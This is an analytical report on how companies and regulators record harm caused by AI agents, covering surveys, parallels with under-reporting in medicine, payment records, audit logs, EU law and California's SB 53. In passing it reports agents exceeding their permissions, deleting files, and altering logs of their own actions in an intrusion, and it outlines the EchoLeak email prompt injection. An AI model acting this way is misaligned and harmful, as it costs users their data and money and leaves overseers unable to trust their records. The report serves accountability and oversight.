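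Companies that sell agent security paid for several surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, and helped write the questions. In one, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year. In another, *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), conducted only two to four months later, 65% reported an agent-related incident in the past year. Incidents may have become more common, but different people answered the second survey, and its phrase "agent-related incident" is broader than "security incident".

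Zenity, which sponsored the first survey, also overstated one of its results. About 53% of respondents said agents had exceeded their permissions, and 8% said agents never did. Zenity's chief executive described violations as routine for "9 in 10 organizations", counting everyone outside the 8% as having frequent violations.

In GoTo's *The Pulse of Work in 2026* (2026), a quarter of IT leaders said AI mistakes had negatively affected customers or clients, 23% reported a financial impact and 16% reported serious disruption. But the survey covered all kinds of AI, including chatbots. Its sample was 1,250 IT decision-makers and 1,250 other full-time office workers, according to *AI Mistakes Already Impacting Business, Say IT Leaders* (Mousicos, 2026). GoTo sells communication and IT support software, so it has less reason than a security company to make AI look dangerous.

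| Survey and sponsor | Respondents | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| SailPoint | 353 people with security duties, 2025 | 80% had agents act outside their intended scope |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 445 IT and security staff, September and November 2025 | 47% had a security incident involving an agent in the past year |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418 IT and security staff, January 2026 | 65% had an agent-related incident in the past year |
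| EMA, for Cequence | 202 IT and security leaders, published August 2026 | 65% had an out-of-scope action; 29% had a measurable impact |
| GoTo | 1,250 IT decision-makers, November 2025 to January 2026 | 25% said AI mistakes had affected customers or clients |

These are shares of respondents, so they don't show how often an agent does harm. A company where an agent placed one wrong order counts the same as one where this happens every day. Companies that use agents heavily also have more chances to experience an incident. If one run in 10,000 goes wrong, a company with 1,000 runs a year has about a 10% chance of at least one bad run, and a company with 20,000 runs has an 86% chance. The share of companies with incidents can therefore rise as companies use agents more, even if each run becomes safer.

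The GoTo survey also suggests how information gets lost inside a company. Among employees, 14% had reported an AI error to a manager and been told to stay quiet. However, 17% admitted blaming AI for a mistake of their own, which could inflate the number of errors attributed to AI. Neither figure can be used to correct an incident count, because each is a share of employees, not of errors.

### Companies that can't see their agents

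In the EMA survey, 46% of respondents could not easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done over the previous 30 days. SailPoint found that only 52% could track and audit all the data their agents accessed. WitnessAI's *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that 18% of organisations using or testing agents had a formal, security-approved inventory of all their agents, and 49% monitored them continuously. WitnessAI sells AI security products too.

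A company's confidence that it can see its AI agents is a poor guide to whether it can. In the Token Security survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident in their view of their agents, yet 82% had discovered agents in the past year that they hadn't known about. At least half of the respondents must therefore have been in both groups.

It can also be hard to tell an agent's actions from a person's. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) describes a survey of 228 IT and security professionals that the Cloud Security Alliance conducted for Aembit, which sells access management for agents. Of the respondents, 43% said agents used shared accounts, and 31% said agents worked under a human user's identity, as the office manager's agent did when it deleted "2023-old".

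In the survey, 32% of organisations said they could distinguish agents' actions from people's "very clearly". The report's summary states that the other 68% "cannot clearly distinguish" them, but that figure includes any that could usually tell. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever started it, though most of these agreed only "somewhat" and Baron did not test whether they could.

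Poor monitoring can distort incident figures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents have acted out of scope at all of 100 companies. Half monitor their agents well and have a 90% chance of noticing, while the other half have a 40% chance. About 65 companies would report a problem. If the second half then installed good monitoring, about 90 would, although the agents had not changed. Researchers could look for this effect by publishing incident rates separately for companies with and without monitoring.

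Complaints from outsiders don't seem to reveal much of the harm that companies fail to record. Only seven of the 202 organisations in the EMA survey most often learned of out-of-scope actions from a customer or partner, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. This may be because agents seldom harm outsiders, companies usually notice first, or the people harmed don't know that an agent was involved.

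### How much voluntary reporting misses

Nobody has an independent count of the harm that agents cause, so surveys alone can't show how much of it companies miss. Such counts exist for some kinds of harm in medicine and consumer protection, and researchers have compared them with what people reported.

Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects of medicines to national monitoring schemes. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked for such reactions intensively, then checked how many had reached a reporting scheme. In the median study, 94% had not. In the middle half of the studies, this share ranged from 82% to 98%.

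That range makes it hard to correct a count of reported reactions. The true number is about six times the count if reports miss 82% of reactions, and 50 times if they miss 98%.

Serious reactions often went unreported too. In five general practice studies, the median share missed was 80% for serious reactions and 95% for all reactions. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was also 95%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* gives an extreme example from Canada, where only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national scheme over six years. The same review describes one Australian centre where staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions, so low reporting isn't inevitable.

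The independent count can also miss cases. *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared British hospital admissions with voluntary reports for 20 kinds of drug reaction. Depending on the reaction, the number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of admissions. A figure above 100% means that the hospital records missed cases or that the two sources classified them differently.

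Hospitals also ask their own staff to report harm to patients. The inspector general's office at the US health department (HHS OIG) tested how well this works. Doctors reviewed a national sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, and identified cases where medical care had caused harm. The office then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems contained those cases. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) found that the systems had captured 40 of the 293 cases (14%), including only two of the 18 that led to death or permanent disability. Some hospitals may have failed to find or share old reports, so the true share could be somewhat higher.

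Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 harms from catheters. Falls are sudden and staff had been trained to report them, while infections develop slowly and can look like ordinary complications. For 62% of harms, administrators thought staff had seen nothing to report, for example because there was no obvious error or the harm was a known side effect. In 5% of cases, symptoms appeared only after the patient had gone home.

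The office repeated the exercise with patients discharged in 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals missed 49% of 266 harms, captured 94 (35%) and gave unclear answers about the rest. Severe harms were no more likely to be captured than temporary ones. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm.

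The rise from 14% to 35% is partly due to a broader measure, since the second study also counted harms captured by surveillance systems that don't depend on staff reports. Among those systems, reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured harms, and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. Hospitals reported only five of the 15 captured harms that they were legally required to report to the authorities.

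The US Federal Trade Commission has surveyed consumers about whether they had been defrauded and whom they told. Keith Anderson's 2021 analysis of these surveys found that fewer than 5% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about businesses. A person who has lost $40 may reasonably decide that complaining isn't worth the time, and so could someone whose AI agent bought the wrong item.

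The percentages don't apply to agents. Nurses have training, a place to send reports and a chart that lists the patient's treatments. An office worker who can't find a folder usually has none of these, which suggests people report an even smaller share of agent harm. But software can search an agent's transcripts and a storage company's logs far more easily than doctors can review charts, so a company that looks for harm might find a larger share of it than a hospital does.

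The pattern of which harms go unreported is more likely to carry over from hospitals to AI agents. Deleting a live database is like a patient's fall, because it is sudden and obviously wrong. A slightly wrong figure that an agent copies into 200 invoices is more like a catheter infection. If a company had 17 harms of each kind and reported them at the hospitals' rates, its records would contain 17 of the first kind and one of the second. Multiplying the total to account for under-reporting would not correct this imbalance, and the company could spend too much of its safety budget on preventing harms like database deletions.

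### One wrong order

Every purchase leaves a record with both a shop and a bank, so payments seem easier to count than lost folders. But those records show what the agent ordered and paid for, which may differ from what the user asked for.

Suppose that the user who wanted printer cartridges had given a shopping agent access to a shop account with a saved debit card. The agent spends $90 on cartridges for the wrong printer. The shop's record contains the user's account, the product, the price and the delivery address. The bank's record contains the shop's name, the date, the amount and the card, but usually not the product. Only the transcript contains both the instruction and the order. The user now has several options, and none of them is likely to produce a record of an agent's mistake:

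| What the user does | How it is likely to be recorded |
|---|---|
| Returns the cartridges without explanation | A change of mind, often called buyer's remorse |
| Tells the shop it sent the wrong product | A customer error, because the parcel matches the order |
| Tells the bank the goods were not as described | A dispute that the shop should win, because the goods match its listing |
| Tells the bank "I didn't make this purchase" | A fraud claim, and perhaps later a false one |
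| Keeps the cartridges or throws them away | A normal sale |

Card networks sort disputes into broad groups, such as fraud, processing errors and complaints about goods. An agent's order for the wrong cartridges doesn't fit any of them well. No criminal used the card, the payment went through correctly and the shop sent what the agent had ordered. The user may sincerely claim fraud, since they never chose that product. The shop can answer with evidence that the order came from the user's account and went to their usual address. The bank may then treat the claim as "friendly fraud", the industry's term for disputes over purchases that the customer or their household made.

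US law probably treats the purchase as authorised. Regulation E limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers out of their bank accounts, including debit card payments. It defines these as transfers that another person initiates without actual authority and that bring the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card, password or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that this person is no longer authorised. The official commentary applies the exclusion even when the person exceeds the authority given. A consumer who lends a relative a debit card for groceries is therefore liable if the relative uses it to buy a television.

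These words apply less clearly to software, because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. If the agent is only a tool, the user made the purchase. If the company behind the agent counts as the other person, the user gave that company access. Either way, the user would probably have to rely on the shop's returns policy or a claim against the agent's vendor. Credit cards fall under Regulation Z, where the test is whether the other person had actual, implied or apparent authority. An agent that the user connected to a saved card would probably have that authority.

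The answer is less certain if an attacker hides instructions on a web page and the agent follows them. The user gave the agent access but didn't mean to let the attacker spend anything. SailPoint's question put both situations in one category, "Ordered something (supply chain, got phished, etc.)", so its 16% doesn't show how many companies had an agent that simply bought the wrong thing.

Mistaken transfers can be harder to undo than mistaken purchases. If a user asks an agent to send $500 to a plumber and it picks another contact with the same surname, there is no shop to accept a return. The bank sees a customer paying someone in their own address book, and an instant payment may be impossible to reverse unless the recipient agrees. Regulation E generally gives consumers 60 days to report an error after the bank sends the statement that shows it, so a user who doesn't notice a small wrong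 payment for three months could be too late to dispute it.

### Records of the user's instruction

Payment companies have begun to record more about purchases by agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, stores the user's instructions in "mandates", digitally signed statements. Altering a mandate invalidates its signature. If the user is present, a cart mandate records the exact products and price that the user approved. If the agent will buy something later, an intent mandate records the conditions in advance, such as the type of product and the highest acceptable price. A payment mandate can show the card network and the bank that an agent was involved.

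In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced schemes that replace the card number with a token, a substitute number tied to a particular agent. Under Visa Intelligent Commerce, users can limit the agent's spending, and Visa receives purchase information that it can use in disputes. In October 2025, Visa added the Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets an agent sign its requests so that a shop can recognise it. The tokens in Mastercard's Agent Pay let banks and shops distinguish an agent's purchase from one that the cardholder made directly.

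How much these records would help in the cartridge case depends on how the instruction was worded. If an intent mandate named the printer model, anyone comparing it with the order could see that the agent had made a mistake. But the wrong order would satisfy a mandate for "printer cartridges, up to $100" or a spending limit of $100.

A signature proves that the user approved a statement, but not that they read it closely or that it matches their original request. If the agent puts the wrong cartridges in the cart and the user taps "approve", the signed cart mandate becomes evidence against the user. That is fair to the shop, which did nothing wrong. But anyone counting agent errors from disputes would record the case as the user's mistake, even though the agent chose the product. To count it correctly, they would need the original request as well as the mandate.

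Tokens tied to agents would let banks publish a dispute rate for agent purchases, but that rate would be a poor measure of wrong orders. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents make 1 million purchases and get 2% of them wrong. If users dispute one in 20 of the 20,000 wrong products and return or keep the rest, banks will see 1,000 disputes, a rate of 0.1%. If people shopping for themselves also dispute 0.1% of their purchases, for other reasons, agents will look as reliable as people. Banks would also count an agent's purchases through an ordinary browser as the customer's own, just as researchers count unmarked commits as human.

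## Records kept in advance: logs, agent identity and law

Signed payment mandates help in a dispute because they exist before anyone complains. Most agent actions leave no such record, and nobody can create one afterwards. To trace a harm that surfaces late, an investigator needs to know which agent acted, on whose behalf, with what permission and on what instruction. The investigator also needs some record of what the affected system contained before the action.

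### One deletion, two log entries

When the office manager's agent deleted "2023-old", the storage company's audit log listed only her account. The table compares that entry with a fuller one the company could have kept if the agent had identified itself.

| Field | Entry naming only the user | Entry naming agent, user and authority |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:07 | 14:07 |
| Action | Delete folder "2023-old" | Delete folder "2023-old" |
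| Actor | Office manager | File agent, session 5521 |
| On behalf of | No such field | Office manager |
| Delegated authority | No such field | List, move and delete files on the shared drive until 17:00 |
| Approval | No such field | None for this action |
| Instruction | No such field | Link to the request to free up space |

Suppose somebody notices four months later that the contracts are missing. The first entry points to the office manager, who doesn't remember the folder and may conclude that she deleted it by accident. The second points to a particular agent session and shows that the agent had permission to delete files, so the firm can ask why it chose that folder and who gave it such broad access.

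Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, already keeps entries somewhat like the second one. Datadog's *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* explains that when one of its own agents acts for a user, the agent's name goes in the field that normally holds the user's, and the user's name goes in a separate "delegator" field. Another field gives the mode, which is "interactive" if a user was present and approved the action, and "autonomous" if a system event triggered it without a user. The office manager's case fits neither mode well, because she made the request but never approved the deletion.

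Administrators can still overlook an agent's actions in such a log. Searching for a person's ID in the usual field returns only what that person did directly, so the administrator also has to search the delegator field. The new fields are missing for some of Datadog's own products, including agents that customers build with its Agent Builder. Agents from other companies look like ordinary use of an access key unless they connect through Datadog's MCP (Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools) server, because the log labels those calls.

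Other services face the same limit, because they can't name an agent that logs in with a person's password or key.

### Linking records across companies

Better log entries at one company don't help much when a task passes through several companies. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

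Their proposal is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. Each party would keep its own records, and all the records of one task would share an identifier. The draft describes four types:

| Record | What it captures | Possible entry for the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Requests, replies and approvals | The user asks for a cheap flight |
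| Delegation | Who passed which powers to whom | The user's agent lets the agency's agent buy one economy ticket |
| Authorisation transition | A change in permissions | The user approves a higher price |
| Action | What happened at the service, recorded there | The airline issues a business-class ticket |

If the records looked like this, the mistake would lie somewhere after the first delegation, with the agency's agent or the airline's.

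The service would record each request as it arrived, whatever the agent reported, and a separate organisation would ideally hold the records. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent's record of itself can't prove much to an outsider. The Hugging Face intrusion supports their argument, since OpenAI's agents had worked on altering logs of their own actions. For important actions, the draft adds a public register that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones.

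The draft would not help if a service refused to keep records or if all the parties colluded. It is also far from being a standard. The IETF declined a request for a session on the subject in July 2026, according to the document history of Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026). The two authors published a revised draft in September, but it has no formal standing and its field names are placeholders. Chocron and colleagues' canaries need less cooperation from operators, but they work only while an agent is active.

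### Missing entries in Microsoft's logs

Investigators tend to trust audit logs, so a gap in one can mislead them. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found by accident that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, sometimes summarised a file without leaving the expected entry in the customer's audit log. He was testing a product that relied on the log. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, a researcher at another company had reported the same problem about a year earlier.

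Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it on 17 August, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. Three days earlier, Microsoft told Korman that it had no plans to disclose the flaw. It also declined to give the flaw a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track vulnerabilities. Unless Microsoft later changed its mind, customers had to learn about the flaw from Korman's post or from the news.

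Microsoft explained that the fix would reach customers automatically, so they had nothing to install. That policy is reasonable for most flaws, but fixing a log doesn't restore the entries it failed to record. A hospital or law firm that had used the old log to find out who had opened a file would need to know that the answer might be wrong.

Accounts differ on how serious the gap was. heise online's *AI assistant* calls the logs falsified, while Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a gap in the details recorded when Copilot used files in SharePoint Online, Microsoft's document store. Korman doesn't report a case of the gap hiding harm, though the missing entries would make such a case hard to find. Separately, Knowles's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that Microsoft's tool for building agents had failed to log four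 kinds of administrative change in 2025, and that two still did not appear consistently in March 2026.

A company can test its log by performing known actions and checking that each one appears. If a log loses 5% of entries at random, 60 test actions have about a 95% chance of exposing the problem. But the gap in Copilot's log depended on how the user worded the request, so tests with ordinary wording could all have passed.

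### What developers would keep

The service's log shows what happened to the folder, but an investigator also needs the developer's records to work out why. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers, and companies that deploy agents, keep three kinds:

| Kind of record | What it includes | What it could show about "2023-old" |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Everything that goes into and out of the model and the software around it, with times and identifiers for the session and model | The request, the list of folders and the call to delete one |
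| System documentation | How the developer trained and tested the system, and what changed in each version | Whether a recent update had made the agent more willing to delete files |
| Tool records | What the agent tried to do, how it got access, what the tool returned and the tool's state before and after | What the folder contained |

They would keep complete activity logs for a default period, and longer if someone opened an investigation. Logs from riskier uses, such as agents with access to shopping accounts, could last longer even if nobody had reported a problem. Incident reports would contain redacted logs, and investigators could ask for fuller ones. In serious cases, investigators might also need secure access to the version of the model that caused the harm.

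Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for these records with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public reports don't show whether the model misclassified the instructions as a user's request or identified them as an outsider's and followed them anyway. Those failures could need different fixes, and the model's reasoning text might help investigators tell them apart.

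Even a complete transcript may not show which step caused the harm. An investigator can change one step and rerun the agent, but language models choose their output partly at random, so later steps may change even if the edit didn't affect them. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, demonstrates this with a simulated four-step process in which one step looks up information, a later step acts on it, and the other two have no effect on the result. When every later step used fresh random numbers, the first step, which had no effect on the result, had the same measured effect as the lookup, because rerunning the process from the first step repeated the lookup too.

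Reusing the original random numbers solved that problem, and both useless steps then scored zero. But in about one run in ten the lookup also scored zero, because its direct effect and its effect through the later step cancelled out. Mahale therefore wants developers to record the random numbers as well, so that an investigator can tell a step that did nothing from one whose effects cancelled out.

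Mahale's method and an existing one also picked out different steps as the cause in 52 of 60 simulated runs. The existing method identifies the point where the outcome became inevitable, while Mahale's identifies the step whose own choice changed the outcome. An investigator would have to say which of the two they are reporting. Mahale has tested the method only on simple simulations, and a hosted model's output can vary between reruns for other reasons, such as server load.

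### The costs of keeping more

How long a log needs to last depends on how late the harm surfaces. The next table uses the exponential delay from the earlier worked example, in which half of harms surface within 30 days, and adds a slower case. It leaves out harm that never surfaces.

| Median delay | Surfaces after a 30-day log has gone | After a six-month log has gone | After a two-year log has gone |
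|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 1.5% | Almost none |
| Six months | 89% | 50% | 6% |

Storage is cheap for text but not for pictures. Suppose a vendor handles 1 million runs a day and pays 2 cents a month for each gigabyte. If a transcript takes up 200 kilobytes, keeping six months of them costs about $730 a month. If each run also includes 100 megabytes of screenshots from a browser, the bill rises to about $370,000. (These figures are invented.)

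Privacy is a harder problem. A transcript can contain medical letters, customer lists and passwords the agent used, so a large archive of transcripts is attractive to thieves. If the agent that published the cloud key had also written the key to its log, the key could have leaked from there too. EU privacy law also limits how long companies may keep personal data. Removing names reduces the risk but can make it impossible to notify victims, as OpenAI found when its agents posted users' images.

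Linking records creates a privacy problem. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that services that share an identifier can use it to follow a user's activity from one to the next. They suggest giving each service a different identifier unless it needs to match records itself. They would also allow the public register to hold only a hash, a short code computed from a record, which would no longer match if anyone altered the record. But a hash can't replace a conversation the company has since deleted.

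A company could delete transcripts after six months but keep a short entry for several years listing the agent, the user, the action and the permission. If it discovered a missing folder after two years, it could still learn that an agent had deleted the folder. It probably couldn't learn why, but it would know enough to count the case correctly.

These records may not show the effect of an action. Even a perfect log of the deletion would list the files in "2023-old" but not show that they were the firm's only signed copies.

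### The EU's AI Act

Voluntary logging depends on companies being willing to pay for records that may be used against them. The EU's AI Act requires some logging, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An agent that tidies an office's shared drive would usually fall outside this category.

The Act places its main duties on providers (companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name) and deployers (roughly, the operators). Providers must design high-risk systems to log events automatically, and both parties must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also keep their technical documentation for ten years, so the description of how a system was meant to work will usually outlast the logs of what it did.

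These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. For AI in products covered by separate EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it set the start date as 2 August 2028. The stated reasons are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The harm may be indirect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. Providers must report as soon as they establish a link to the AI system or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident.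 They therefore have no reason to report an incident if nobody suspects that an AI system played a part.

It is debatable whether Article 73 already has any practical effect. The 2026 regulation doesn't postpone it, and Mahale treats it as in force since 2 August 2026. But the regulation does postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so a provider could argue that it has nothing to report until December 2027. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting form before the postponement, so neither document settles the question.

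If Mahale is right, providers must already investigate serious incidents, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later inquiry. But for about 16 months they have no duty under the Act to keep the logs an investigator would need.

Mahale also argues that the logging rules don't fit systems made of several agents. The provisions on documentation and logs never use the words "agent" or "multi-agent", and the Act treats a whole chain of models and tools as one AI system. A provider could therefore log enough to monitor overall performance but not enough to tell which agent caused a particular decision. Each company has to keep only the logs under its control, so there may be nobody who holds logs of the full sequence. Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is the only use for which the Act sets out the minimum that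 logs must contain.

Lawmakers often choose broad wording so that a law doesn't become outdated, and technical standards can supply the missing detail. A draft European standard for AI logging, which was out for consultation until August 2026, may do this. The Commission gave the standards bodies little guidance, however, asking only that the standard cover what the Act's article on logging requires. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their suppliers on the information and access the providers need, and these agreements could cover logs. The 2026 regulation mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the organisations that check whether products comply.

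Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty, whatever their customers use the models for. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This could cover an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion, but a missing folder is unlikely to be serious enough to report.

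### Compensation when proof is missing

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People harmed by a product can claim compensation without proving that the company was careless, but they still have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

Three rules make this easier when the company holds the evidence:

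- If a claimant presents enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- If the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, the court must also presume a defect.
- If technical complexity makes a defect or its link to the damage excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume what the claimant can't prove, provided that the claimant shows it is likely.

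The company can try to rebut each presumption. The outcome is less clear if a vendor deleted the transcript after 30 days under its normal policy, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence that the company has. Courts could decide that such a vendor has nothing to disclose, which would reward vendors for keeping records only briefly. The third rule would then matter most, but a claimant who doesn't suspect an agent will not invoke it.

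The directive counts the destruction or corruption of data as damage, which is a significant change for people who use agents at home. If an agent asked to sort family photographs deletes them, the owner could claim for the financial loss, such as the cost of recovering them. If the owner can restore them from a backup at no cost, there would probably be no loss to claim for.

The directive would not cover many of the harms in earlier examples. Only individuals can claim, and data that people use for work, even partly, is excluded, so the firm could not claim compensation for "2023-old". The directive also excludes purely financial losses, such as the $90 spent on the wrong cartridges or the bill for servers that a thief rented with a stolen key. Victims would have to rely on contracts or other national laws.

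The time limits allow for harm that is discovered late. A claimant has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Someone who blamed the damage on a failing hard drive for two years could still have time to sue. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. Both periods are far longer than the six months for which the AI Act will require logs to be kept.

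EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws that put the directive into effect. If a country is late, a claimant there generally can't use the directive directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. The old rules still cover an agent that reached the market before the deadline, unless a later change is substantial enough for the law to treat it as a new product.

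### Incident reporting in US states

American states have set much higher thresholds for reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law lists four kinds of incident:

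- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception

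New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours but is also aimed at catastrophic risks.

The PocketOS deletion disrupted car rental firms and their customers for a weekend, but it would not meet California's thresholds. Even the Hugging Face intrusion might not qualify, since it caused no known deaths or injuries. It is most likely to qualify under the fourth category, because the agents worked on altering logs of their own actions, but regulators would have to decide whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

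These thresholds make sense for an emergency office, which could do little with thousands of reports of minor file losses, but they make official totals a poor guide to ordinary losses. California's office must publish anonymised summaries of the reports every year from 2027, and a summary could list no incidents even if agents had deleted many small firms' files. The reporting period also starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that finds a January incident in August can still report it on time.
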